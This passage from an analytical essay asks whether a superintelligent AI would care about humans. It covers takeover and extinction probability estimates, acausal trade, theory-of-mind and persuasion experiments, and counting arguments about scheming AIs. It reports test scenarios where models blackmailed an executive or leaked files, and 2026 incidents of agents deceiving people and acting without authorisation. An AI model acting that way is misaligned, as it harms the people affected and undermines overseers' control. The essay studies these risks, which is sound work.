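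One critic of Yudkowsky's essay objected that people fight back when their resources are taken, and that other AIs may learn to distrust an agent that takes them. The critic also argued that our atoms are worth very little, since similar ones are plentiful elsewhere. This is a good argument for peace among parties that can hurt each other, but it is much weaker if a system can kill everyone before anyone responds, as Yudkowsky expects, and if no other AI objects.

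Katja Grace (2023) argues that ants have plenty to offer us, in response to the common dismissal of trade between AI and humans on the grounds that we don't trade with ants. Ants could clean pipes, look for leaks inside walls or sweep up crumbs. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, and Grace estimates that such a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 a day. We can't force ants to do this, and we don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. Even "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a useful bargain to offer ants, and it takes few concepts to understand. An AI could tell us what it wanted and what it would give us in return.

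Grace's argument shows that a large difference in intelligence doesn't by itself rule out trade. But ants can do things that we can't, and she concedes that AI may at some point do everything better than humans can. Getting out of the way would then be one of the few services we could still offer, and it would be worth something to the AI only while removing us took more resources than trading with us.

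Humans might survive because someone other than the AI values them. An AI that spreads through space could meet aliens who care about us, or who merely collect civilisations. It might keep records of people and sell the aliens a copy, and they might run the people as software in something like a zoo. Yudkowsky and Soares call a sale to aliens the most plausible way they know for humans to go on living after such an AI, though they don't regard it as a happy ending.

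The reward for sparing humans might even come from parties the AI never meets. In acausal trade, each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do, without contact between them. For example, people in a world where AI went well might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have conquered humanity, and reward the ones that spare humans. An AI that really had conquered humanity, but couldn't rule out being in such a simulation, would then have a reason to spare humans too. Christiano thinks such arguments are fairly strong when sparing humans would require so little. Soares says that one version of them has looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has examined it closely. It isn't clear that a superintelligence would accept such a bargain, or that enough distant parties would want to offer one.

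### Putting numbers on it

Greenblatt's notes give his subjective probabilities for what happens if AIs that have gone badly against their developers' intentions seize practically all power. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and says that moderate disagreement about the figures shouldn't much change what anyone does.

He guesses that there is about an 85 per cent chance that such an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. That motive could be payment by others as well as concern, so the figure isn't an estimate of how likely concern is. He puts the chance that a small motive would fail, through impatience or a race between AIs for example, at about 20 per cent. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, so the chance that a small motive exists and is enough is about 70 per cent. He also sees perhaps a 30 per cent chance of a large motive, above one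 part in 1,000, which would overcome most of those problems. Including it raises the total slightly.

From there he arrives at a 15 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. He adds 4 per cent for AIs that positively want people dead or altered, and 5 per cent for extinction in the course of the takeover. The total is about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects around 35 per cent of people to die, mostly during the takeover or as a result of industry. Together these come to about half of all people in expectation:

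0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

These figures depend on his definitions. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them against their will into someone very different, but not if they agree to become software. Extinction means that the takeover has killed every human within 300 years. Earlier, in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he had put the chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people at one half, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at two thirds, which made the chance of extinction a third rather than a quarter. He later revised those figures downwards.

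One reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. That included about 1 per cent for preferences from training, 1 per cent for acausal trade with humans elsewhere, and 5 to 10 per cent for trade with aliens of either kind. If the AI won't spare us without such a motive, extinction is much more likely than Greenblatt thinks.

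The reader's example of what slight concern might look like is an AI that loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. Killing all eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. If it can reach 10²⁰ stars, a conservative figure, a month's delay would lose it about 1.5 billion of them. Taken literally, the example describes an AI that would give up millions of stars to spare us but wouldn't wait a month. All of humanity matters less than a ten-trillionth as much to it as the stars it can reach, which is far too little to justify the delay.

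The reader also argued that takeover and concern are unlikely to occur together. If developers could make an AI care about people and keep caring as a superintelligence, they could probably also stop it from seizing power, so an AI that has seized power probably came from developers who could do neither. This would be a strong objection if concern had to be engineered, but Christiano argues that it might not have to be, because humans evolved to be slightly kind without anyone designing them that way. He thinks the chance that an AI cares a little could be as low as a half, but not as low as a tenth.

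## What experiments show about knowledge and concern in present systems

Nobody can check these estimates on a superintelligence, but researchers can test present language models. Some experiments measure the models' knowledge of people, and others test for signs that effects on people influence the models' behavior.

### Who knows where the ball is

Psychologists test whether young children understand other people's beliefs by telling them a story. Anna puts a ball in a box and leaves the room, then Ben moves it to a bag. A child who says Anna will look in the bag has ignored her belief that the ball is still in the box. In 2024 Kosinski found that the language model GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of a set of these false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

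A model that correctly answers a story about a false belief may only be supplying the usual ending, since its training data contains many such stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Ullman that supports this objection. In the original task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often continued as if the person expected chocolate. Later work traced many errors like this to the models' poor grasp of the physical situation, and fewer to a failure to represent beliefs.

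Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 short passages to 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In each passage a character puts an object in one place, such as a box, and somebody moves it to another, such as a basket, either in front of the character or behind his back. The last sentence stops just before the final word, as in "John looks for the book in the". The researchers then calculated

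log odds = ln [ P(box) / P(basket) ]

from the probabilities the model gave to the two words. If the model gives "box" 6 per cent and "basket" 2 per cent, the log odds are ln 3, or about 1.1. They should be positive when John missed the move and negative when he saw it.

Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether John had seen the move. On average they favoured the right word 56.4 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The best model reached 74.5 per cent, and 613 people who each completed one passage were right 82.7 per cent of the time. The models were fairly small and came from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so their scores are a poor guide to the best systems of 2026. The trend with size is more informative, as a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about eight percentage points.

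In the same experiment, both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the sentence described where he "thinks" the book is than when it described where he looks for it. The effect was no larger in people than in many of the models, so people could in principle have learned this habit from the statistics of language alone. But none of the models responded as strongly as people did to whether John had seen the book being moved.

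Testing language models with a game makes it harder for them to succeed by completing a familiar story. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) had 28 models play a game in which people enter and leave a room and objects move between containers. At the end of each round, someone has to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns that person's team a point. Before that, the player can pass without losing anything, or give up half a point to tell someone something or ask a question. Telling a teammate about a change he missed gains half a point overall. Telling him what he already knows loses half a point, and telling an opponent the truth can also help the other team score. A player who always chose the same action would succeed half the time.

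Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to act without writing out any reasoning. The most recent models matched the human players at working out what others knew, believed and intended. With written reasoning, even older models did well, and the best were nearly perfect. The human group was only ten people from online AI alignment channels, and Ackerman uses their scores only to show that the scenarios are clear and the game is playable.

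Ackerman also varied what the models had to keep track of. Models that couldn't write out their reasoning made more mistakes when a teammate's belief changed more often, for instance by becoming false and then true again. Extra events that changed nobody's beliefs had little consistent effect on them. One would expect this pattern if the models were following the teammate's belief, and it is hard to explain if they were only reacting to the story's wording or length.

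Without written reasoning, the models could track what a teammate didn't know, but none did noticeably better than chance at recognising that it might itself be missing information. Human players found this no harder than the other parts of the game. Models that reasoned in writing first were more inclined to lie to opponents, and better at spending half a point on a lie only when the opponent would otherwise have answered correctly. Because the game rewards lying, this is evidence of skill with beliefs but little evidence of whether the models care about the person they deceive.

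Language models still have trouble with longer and more complicated stories. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that leading models now often pass simple false-belief tests but do worse than people on harder ones. GPT-4o's scores on two of these benchmarks rose to nearly the human level when a separate planning program kept track of events for it. Its main difficulty on those two was therefore keeping track of what had happened, which better models or ordinary software can help with. Such benchmarks may measure how well a model follows a sequence of events more than how well it reasons about beliefs.

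*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports another objection, that most tests measure only "literal" theory of mind (predicting behaviour from stated beliefs) and not "functional" theory of mind (adapting to a partner). Ackerman's game partly meets this objection, because the models have to act on what others believe. But each round is independent of the others, and Ackerman cites a 2025 study in which language models did much worse when they had to apply such knowledge over repeated rounds of a game.

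### Inside the network

A model's answers can't show whether it keeps a character's belief separate from the facts or reaches the right word some other way, but researchers can look for the difference in the numbers the network computes as it reads. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that models seem to use the same kind of internal slot for where an object is and where a character thinks it is, and to keep the two apart by controlling which value they retrieve. They use that slot again for beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. If so, the models have something that works as a record of another mind's belief.

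*TrustMI* (2026) adjusts how far assistants trust their users, which comes closer to showing what a model makes of the person typing than its record of where a fictional character thinks the ball is. In one test, attacks on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time at the neutral trust setting and 7.1 per cent at the lowest. The success rate was 42 per cent one step above neutral, but 37.4 per cent at the highest setting. So researchers can raise or lower trust in these models, at least roughly, but this doesn't tell us how well a model judges whether a particular user deserves it.

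### Out-arguing the debaters

If a system can change people's minds better than experts can, it has some usable knowledge of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about an unrelated topic. A later experiment did the same with professional canvassers.

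| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Many came back for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points after this coaching.

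In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI did not need a close understanding of each person to do this. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and whether the claims were true made little difference.

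The researchers had also told the models which strategy to use, based on earlier studies of what persuades people, so some of the knowledge about people came from the researchers. The models themselves found arguments that would appeal to someone in Britain on a given topic and kept up a conversation about them. Even at human speed, they did this as well as coached champions. This is good evidence that the models know what generally persuades people, but weak evidence that they had worked out what any one person wanted.

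The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision about donating. A superintelligence that needed lasting support from people would have to persuade them in a way that lasted longer, or keep talking to them.

### Ten American lives

Researchers have mostly tried to find out how much weight a model gives people by asking it to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The models had to state their preference by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question, swapped the order of the options and looked for a score for each outcome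 that would explain the choices.

They treated each outcome's score as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's mean is one point higher and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The larger the model, the better such scores fitted its choices. The largest models also contradicted themselves less, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples that the researchers checked.

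To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from different groups and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a × ln N + b.

If a is 1 for both Americans and Japanese, and b is 2.3 points higher for Japanese, then ten American lives score the same as one Japanese life, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The researchers found roughly this exchange rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model also seemed to trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and to rank its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

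The shape of the curve is as odd as the exchange rates. Saving two people instead of one adds a × ln 2 to the score, and so does saving eight billion instead of four billion. A superintelligence that maximised such a function would treat losing half of humanity as about as bad as losing one of two people. But the curve was fitted to answers about the quantities in the questions, and it may not hold for numbers this large.

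Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems in a meaningful sense. They could predict a model's preferences from its internal activity, more accurately for larger models. GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, renamed the options or placed the questions inside long programming tasks. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models chose the option that ranked highest in their preferences more than 60 per cent of the time.

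Mazeika and colleagues' questions gave models no way to say that two outcomes were equally good. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries.

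Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They noticed that a model with no preference often picks "A" whichever outcome comes first. Because they averaged over both orders, these answers counted as a tie. The country ranking remained after averaging, so it isn't just a habit of picking a letter. They also observed that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly, and "no preference" could be another such denial. But the ranking could also be a tie-breaker that the model uses only when it has to choose.

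Other models show the same pattern as GPT-4o. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer that two options were equal or that it depends. When asked directly about their preferences, they gave one of these answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. Answers that change with the wording could still reflect values, though. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that people's moral judgements also shift with the order and phrasing of questions, and that nobody has settled whether the effect is larger in language models than in people.

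Asking more questions of the same type won't show whether the rankings are goals or ways of answering. If a model has a goal that includes people, that goal should affect what the model does while it works on other tasks.

### Working for a good cause

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with writing competitions. They first reproduced the rankings in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted scores predicted 94 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back, so the preferences were at least as orderly as before. They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The outcome was often saving the lives of a certain number of people of a given nationality or religion.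 Each model wrote one entry for an outcome it ranked highly and another for an outcome it ranked low. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing about the sponsor.

The table gives the average result of this comparison and three others. If the difference in the instructions had no effect, each figure would be about 50 per cent.

| Entry written with | Compared with | Share of decided contests it won |
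|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high | An outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| A plea to make a real effort | No such plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause that would get the money | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better, because a plea for effort improved their work. But they wrote no better for a prize they claimed to prefer than for no prize. Suppose that extra effort raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points and the prize is saving a hundred lives. Trying harder would then save ten more lives on average for little extra work, so a system that gave those lives weight would have reason to do it.

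This is the strongest evidence here that a model can state a ranking without working towards what it ranks highly. But the models may instead have not believed in the sponsor, or never connected the quality of an essay with the fate of the people in the prize. A plea for effort makes that connection for them. The result also covers only seven models and four writing tasks, and a model that acts over many steps might behave differently.

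The last row of the table is the closest these experiments come to showing a model putting people first. When winning would fund something harmful, the models did worse work, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. In a person, we would probably call this conscience, but Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop in quality may be a weakened form of a trained refusal. The result is also hard to reconcile with the first row, because a system that cared about the victims of a bad cause should also care about the beneficiaries of a good one, unless avoiding harm matters much more to it than doing good, as it does to many people.

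### When harming someone would help

A model has few opportunities to harm anyone by writing essays. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of scenarios in which a model working for a company could achieve something by harming the company or someone in it. In one, the model could blackmail an executive, and in another it could pass confidential files to a competitor. The study became a standard example of misaligned behaviour in language models, although the companies and the executive were fictional.

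Part of *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of a method for improving models' ethical reasoning, recreated these two situations with newer models. The harmful action occurred in none of the 16 combinations it tested. The models clearly refused to pass on the files. Some of their answers about blackmail reached the length limit before they had finished deliberating, though they seemed to be heading towards a refusal.

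This could mean that developers have made their models more considerate. It could also mean that they trained the models on these particular situations, or that the models have read descriptions of them, which have been public for some time. *Narration-of-Thought* doesn't treat the zeros as proof of safety and calls for tests with harder, less public situations.

In 2026, agents being tested also affected people and organisations outside the tests. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) writes that the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an unreleased Anthropic model had tried to deceive a person while pursuing its task. Fourie also writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their systems had taken unauthorised actions outside the test environment.

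Such incidents support the view that these systems know a good deal about people. To deceive someone who might object, an agent needs some idea of what that person will find convincing. The incidents also show that any weight the agent gave to outsiders was too small to change what it did. But a small weight can lead to the same behaviour as no weight, as when the paperclip machine kept its neighbour awake despite a small penalty for waking him.

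Giving outsiders zero weight is therefore only one explanation for these incidents. An agent in a test may assume that everything it encounters is part of the exercise, and so not realize that real people could be hurt. We also rarely hear about agents that encountered outsiders and left them alone. Without knowing how often that happened, we can't tell from the incidents how much weight agents usually give outsiders.

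### What a text-trained superintelligence would start with

A superintelligence trained on human writing, as language models are now, would know that humans exist and would start with a working model of people as agents who believe things, want things and can be wrong. Present systems already have enough of this to win Ackerman's game and to match champion debaters at their own speed. For such a system, the first three of the five questions have a clear answer, and the fourth has at least a partial one, because people write constantly about what they want and what is good for them. A system that learned in some other way, such as by playing a board game against itself, might know nothing about us.

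The evidence on concern is harder to interpret, because a model could treat people well for several reasons. It may give them weight in its final goals, which Christiano thinks could result from training on kind behaviour. It may be repeating what people usually write about the value of a life. It may have learned to avoid certain requests, or have recognised that somebody is testing it. Any of these would lead a model to say it would rather save a child than receive a kayak, so we can't tell from that answer which reason applies.

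Training can also change the answers fairly easily. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 questions to give the same answers as a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Developers could presumably use the same method to make a model rank human lives above everything else. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that such a model might still not write a better essay if doing so would save a life.

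A more telling experiment would put a model in a situation that it believed was real and that was unlike any in its training, then give it a task it could do much better by harming someone. Researchers can't endanger people to run this experiment, so they have to invent the victims, and a model that understands people better is more likely to notice that the victims are invented.

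## What reasoning alone can settle

Nobody can run a fair test of whether a superintelligence would care about people, so any answer has to rest partly on argument. Bostrom thinks predicting what a superintelligence would want need not be hopeless, and he describes three ways to do it. We could look at what its designers intended, if they are competent, or at the human mind it came from, if they copied one. We could also ask which instrumental goals would serve almost any final goal.

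We can learn more from all three about knowledge than about concern. A company that sells an assistant needs it to know about people, so competent designers would make sure it did. They would make it care about people only if they wanted that, rather than obedience or sales, and had found a way to do it. Nobody can infer from the nature of intelligence how competent a particular team will be.

A copy of a human brain would know that humans exist, because it would remember them. It would probably also start with the original person's concern for others, unless the copying corrupted it. That concern may be strong for her children and weak for strangers. Language models inherit less directly from people, because developers train them on human writing instead of copying a brain. The models have learned a great deal about people from that writing, but it is much less clear that they have picked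 up motives from it.

Even a superintelligence with a modest goal has instrumental reasons to learn about people. Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can always check again that there are really 32, and it will keep checking as long as it has nothing better to do. It would also have a reason to watch anyone who might take one. But an agent has no general reason to acquire knowledge it can't use. Bostrom gives the analogy of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. He adds that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. A superintelligence that left its dealings with people to another system might therefore know little about us.

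A system could even come to care about people for instrumental reasons. Bostrom points out that an agent may miss out on good deals if nobody trusts it, so it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others check that it has done so. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that needed people's help might make itself care about them. This would make sense only if their help were worth a permanent change to its goals and if people could inspect those goals, because a system that could fake the change would have no reason to make it.

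### What could exist and what to expect

The orthogonality thesis and Armstrong's narrower version of it in *General purpose intelligence* are claims about which minds could exist, so a single coherent example is enough to establish either one. Such arguments refute the claim that a superintelligence must care about people and the claim that it can't, but they give no reason to expect a caring system rather than an indifferent one.

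*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, uses a die to show the difference between confidence that something will happen and the possibility that it could. You know that one face has a star on it, and three other faces might have one. A reasonable answer to how confident you are that a star will come up is 1/6, but if asked whether one could come up, you might say 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and recommends methods that use terms such as "belief" and "plausibility". An argument that an indifferent superintelligence is possible is like learning that one more face might have a star, without confirming that it does.

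### Two ways to count goals

Many people argue from what is possible to what is probable by counting possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. In this case, the argument is that most possible goals don't involve humans, so a superintelligence will probably be indifferent to us.

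The answer depends on what counts as one goal. Suppose a system's world model contains just ten things it could care about, one of which is people. A goal might be to maximise one of the ten, or it might give each of them a weight, which we can limit to whole numbers.

| What counts as a goal | Possible goals | Goals with zero weight on people | Share with zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thing to maximise | 10 | 9 | 90% |
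| A weight from 0 to 9 on each thing | 10 billion | 1 billion | 10% |
| A weight from −9 to 9 on each thing | 6.1 trillion | 323 billion | 5% |

The first two rows lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. The difference grows as more things are added to its world. With a million things, 99.9999 per cent of the goals in the first row would leave people out, but the share in the second row would still be 10 per cent. The third row is less reassuring than it looks, because about 47 per cent of its goals give people a negative weight, so the system would want them to do badly.

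*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues against this kind of reasoning in general. Its main target is an argument in Carlsmith's report on schemers, AIs that pretend to share our aims until they can safely stop. According to this argument, a schemer could have almost any goal and still behave well in training, whereas an honest system needs a fairly specific one. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest systems, so, other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

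They reply with a parody. In the experiment they describe, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Each answer could be any of 19,999 numbers, so the number of functions that get those 992 problems right, whatever they do on the rest, has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions fail on new problems. If training picked one at random, the network would have practically no chance of learning to add. Yet trained networks do generalise to problems they haven't seen.

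It is possible for a network to do well on its training examples and badly on others. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do this. These networks got nearly all the training examples right but scored under 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training from the same neighbourhood of possible networks reached 98.5 per cent, so it did not lead to the bad networks even though they were close by.

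Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. It works for coins and dice because people make them that way. Even then, it fails if we count every orientation of a die as a possible result, because a die almost never comes to rest on a corner. Some philosophers rescue the principle by applying it only to whatever explains everything else. That would justify treating every possible goal as equally likely if an AI had a slot for its goal and a separate engine that pursued whatever was in the slot. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce this design, because such an AI would have to carry knowledge useful for every goal it might have been given.

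Belrose and Pope hold a view close to Dennett's. They think that describing a system's goal summarises its behaviour, and that there is no further fact about what it really wants. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had worried that evolution can't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, since the dots are usually flies. Belrose and Pope answer that evolution only has to produce frogs that do the right thing in the situations they are likely to meet. That answer works for frogs whose ponds stay much the same, but a superintelligence would create situations that its training never included. A system that valued people and a system that valued good reports about people might then behave very differently for the first time.

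### Counting settings instead

Several readers thought the parody failed because it counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many different settings can produce the same function. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued that simpler functions have more settings that produce them. In a toy network with 30 switches, a function that needs 20 of them in particular positions leaves ten free, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings produce it, while only one setting produces a function that needs all 30. Counting settings therefore favours simple functions, such as the rule for addition, over a list of 992 correct answers followed by nonsense. On this measure the counting argument correctly predicts that networks learn to add.

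One sceptical reader questioned what counting possibilities still contributed. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. When some possibilities are much more probable than others, we learn little from counting them. A defender of counting replied that you multiply the number of possibilities by their probability. He claimed that on every measure he found reasonable, AIs end up caring about something other than human values.

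Readers also disagreed about what simplicity implies for goals. One argued that the simplest goal would obviously have nothing to do with us, and that training couldn't rule it out. A capable system with almost any goal would give the right answers in training because doing so would best serve that goal later. The sceptic pointed to an AI that developers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead. Putting the coin somewhere else in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to fix this, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those games. But the first reader thought such AIs were far from capable of scheming. Their mistakes show in their behaviour, so more data can correct them.

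Training can select for one goal over another only if the two lead to different behaviour during training. A system that understands it is being trained can behave the same way whichever goal it has.

How simple a goal is also depends on the concepts a system already has. A board-game program has no concept of people, so it would need an enormous description of "what people want" to have that as its goal. A language model is trained on human writing, so the same goal may take hardly more description than "paperclips". Nobody has measured this for the goals of a real system, and we can't work it out from the counting argument.

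Carlsmith himself prefers a hazier version of the argument. Models seem to have many ways to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled". It is a fair reason to investigate, but it doesn't yield a number. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent. Showing that an argument provides no evidence for scheming doesn't make scheming improbable, so they support their low estimate with the biases of neural networks, such as a tendency to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does. They only sketch this part of the case.

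### One kindly species

Christiano cites humans' slight concern for weaker creatures as evidence that a superintelligence might care slightly about us. But billions of humans amount to roughly one example here, because their minds are so alike. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the range of possible minds.

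People can reason correctly from the same example and reach different conclusions, because how much it should move them depends on how typical they think it is. Consider three people who each start with a 50 per cent chance that a new kind of highly intelligent mind would have some concern for weaker ones, and then learn that humans have such concern. The first thought that the share of highly intelligent kinds with this concern was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and should move to about 67 per cent. The second gave even odds to the share being 99 per cent or 1 per cent, and should move to about 98 per cent. The third thinks that AIs have nothing relevant in common with humans, and should stay at 50 per cent.

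Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that AIs belong in the same group as humans. Aliens that evolved would probably have motives related to food, injury and offspring, and a social species might also value loyalty and reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Training on human text weakens this objection, because the system gets much of its behaviour from us, but the objection still has some force because the system did not evolve.

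People give money to protect elephants, but large mammals went extinct on most continents after their ancestors arrived. If the donations are used as evidence of what a superintelligence would feel, the extinctions can also be cited as evidence of what it would do.

### Cookies at the office

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to the whole style of argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that a theory of how training shapes motives should also make predictions about the systems we already have, and that a theory that doesn't is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for evidence from a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable.

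The book's online supplement lists some evidence of "alien drives". Models have blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users and encouraged their delusions, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is distinctly human behaviour, and they think a theory of "human drives" explains it better.

That theory has a similar weakness. If blackmail, flattery and cheating all count as human because some people do them, it is hard to say what behaviour would count as alien in a system that learned from human text. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the odd behaviour that unusual prompts can produce. Barnett and colleagues dismiss this because nobody has shown that a superintelligence would face inputs that someone had chosen to confuse it. But a system can find such inputs by itself. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner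 that generates many plans and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to end in a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it tells the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. They reasonably offer this as evidence that such a planner wouldn't scheme, but patients would still go without surgery.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly motives, because developers trained the models to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everybody, and without specific evidence of a plot we rightly ignore the second possibility. We can ignore it because office cookies are common and poisonings are very rare. We have no such record for superintelligences, and the prior odds that one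 would be friendly are what the two sides disagree about.

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to new evidence after the fact. The charge is unfair on this point, because Yudkowsky and his co-authors warned in 2010, long before today's chatbots, that an AI could imitate benevolence. But Barnett and colleagues are right that this prediction makes good behaviour by weak systems almost worthless as evidence.

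One reader replied that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable, so the case has to be partly logical, and that "there's no empirical evidence" doesn't answer a logical argument. That is right, but a valid argument supports its conclusion only as well as its premises are supported, and a premise such as "training produces motives unlike the ones developers wanted" is a claim about the world that needs evidence. Barnett and colleagues offer evidence against it. Evolution can shape behaviour only through the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network. They compare training to upbringing: a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. But the child starts with a human brain, and it is an open question whether a network absorbs values in the same way.

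Systems of intermediate power could provide a better test. Barnett and colleagues observe that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar stage. If models behave well only because they can't get away with behaving badly, their behaviour should get worse as their opportunities improve. The incidents of 2026, in which systems acted without authorisation outside their tests, came after the essay and are at least relevant to this prediction. A steady record of good behaviour would also be evidence against the pessimists' view, though weaker evidence if the systems were willing to wait for a better opportunity.

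How closely a system resembles us doesn't settle whether it gives people any weight. The argument over human and alien drives tends to hide the question in the title of Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response that 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists among the critiques of the book. A system could be quite unlike us and still reliably leave people alone. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that a system very like us could be dangerous, because one person who became superintelligent would have preferences that others don't share, probably selfish ones. Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover*, on the same list, is about the idea that a goal slightly different from ours could lead to a future we would consider worthless.

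### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

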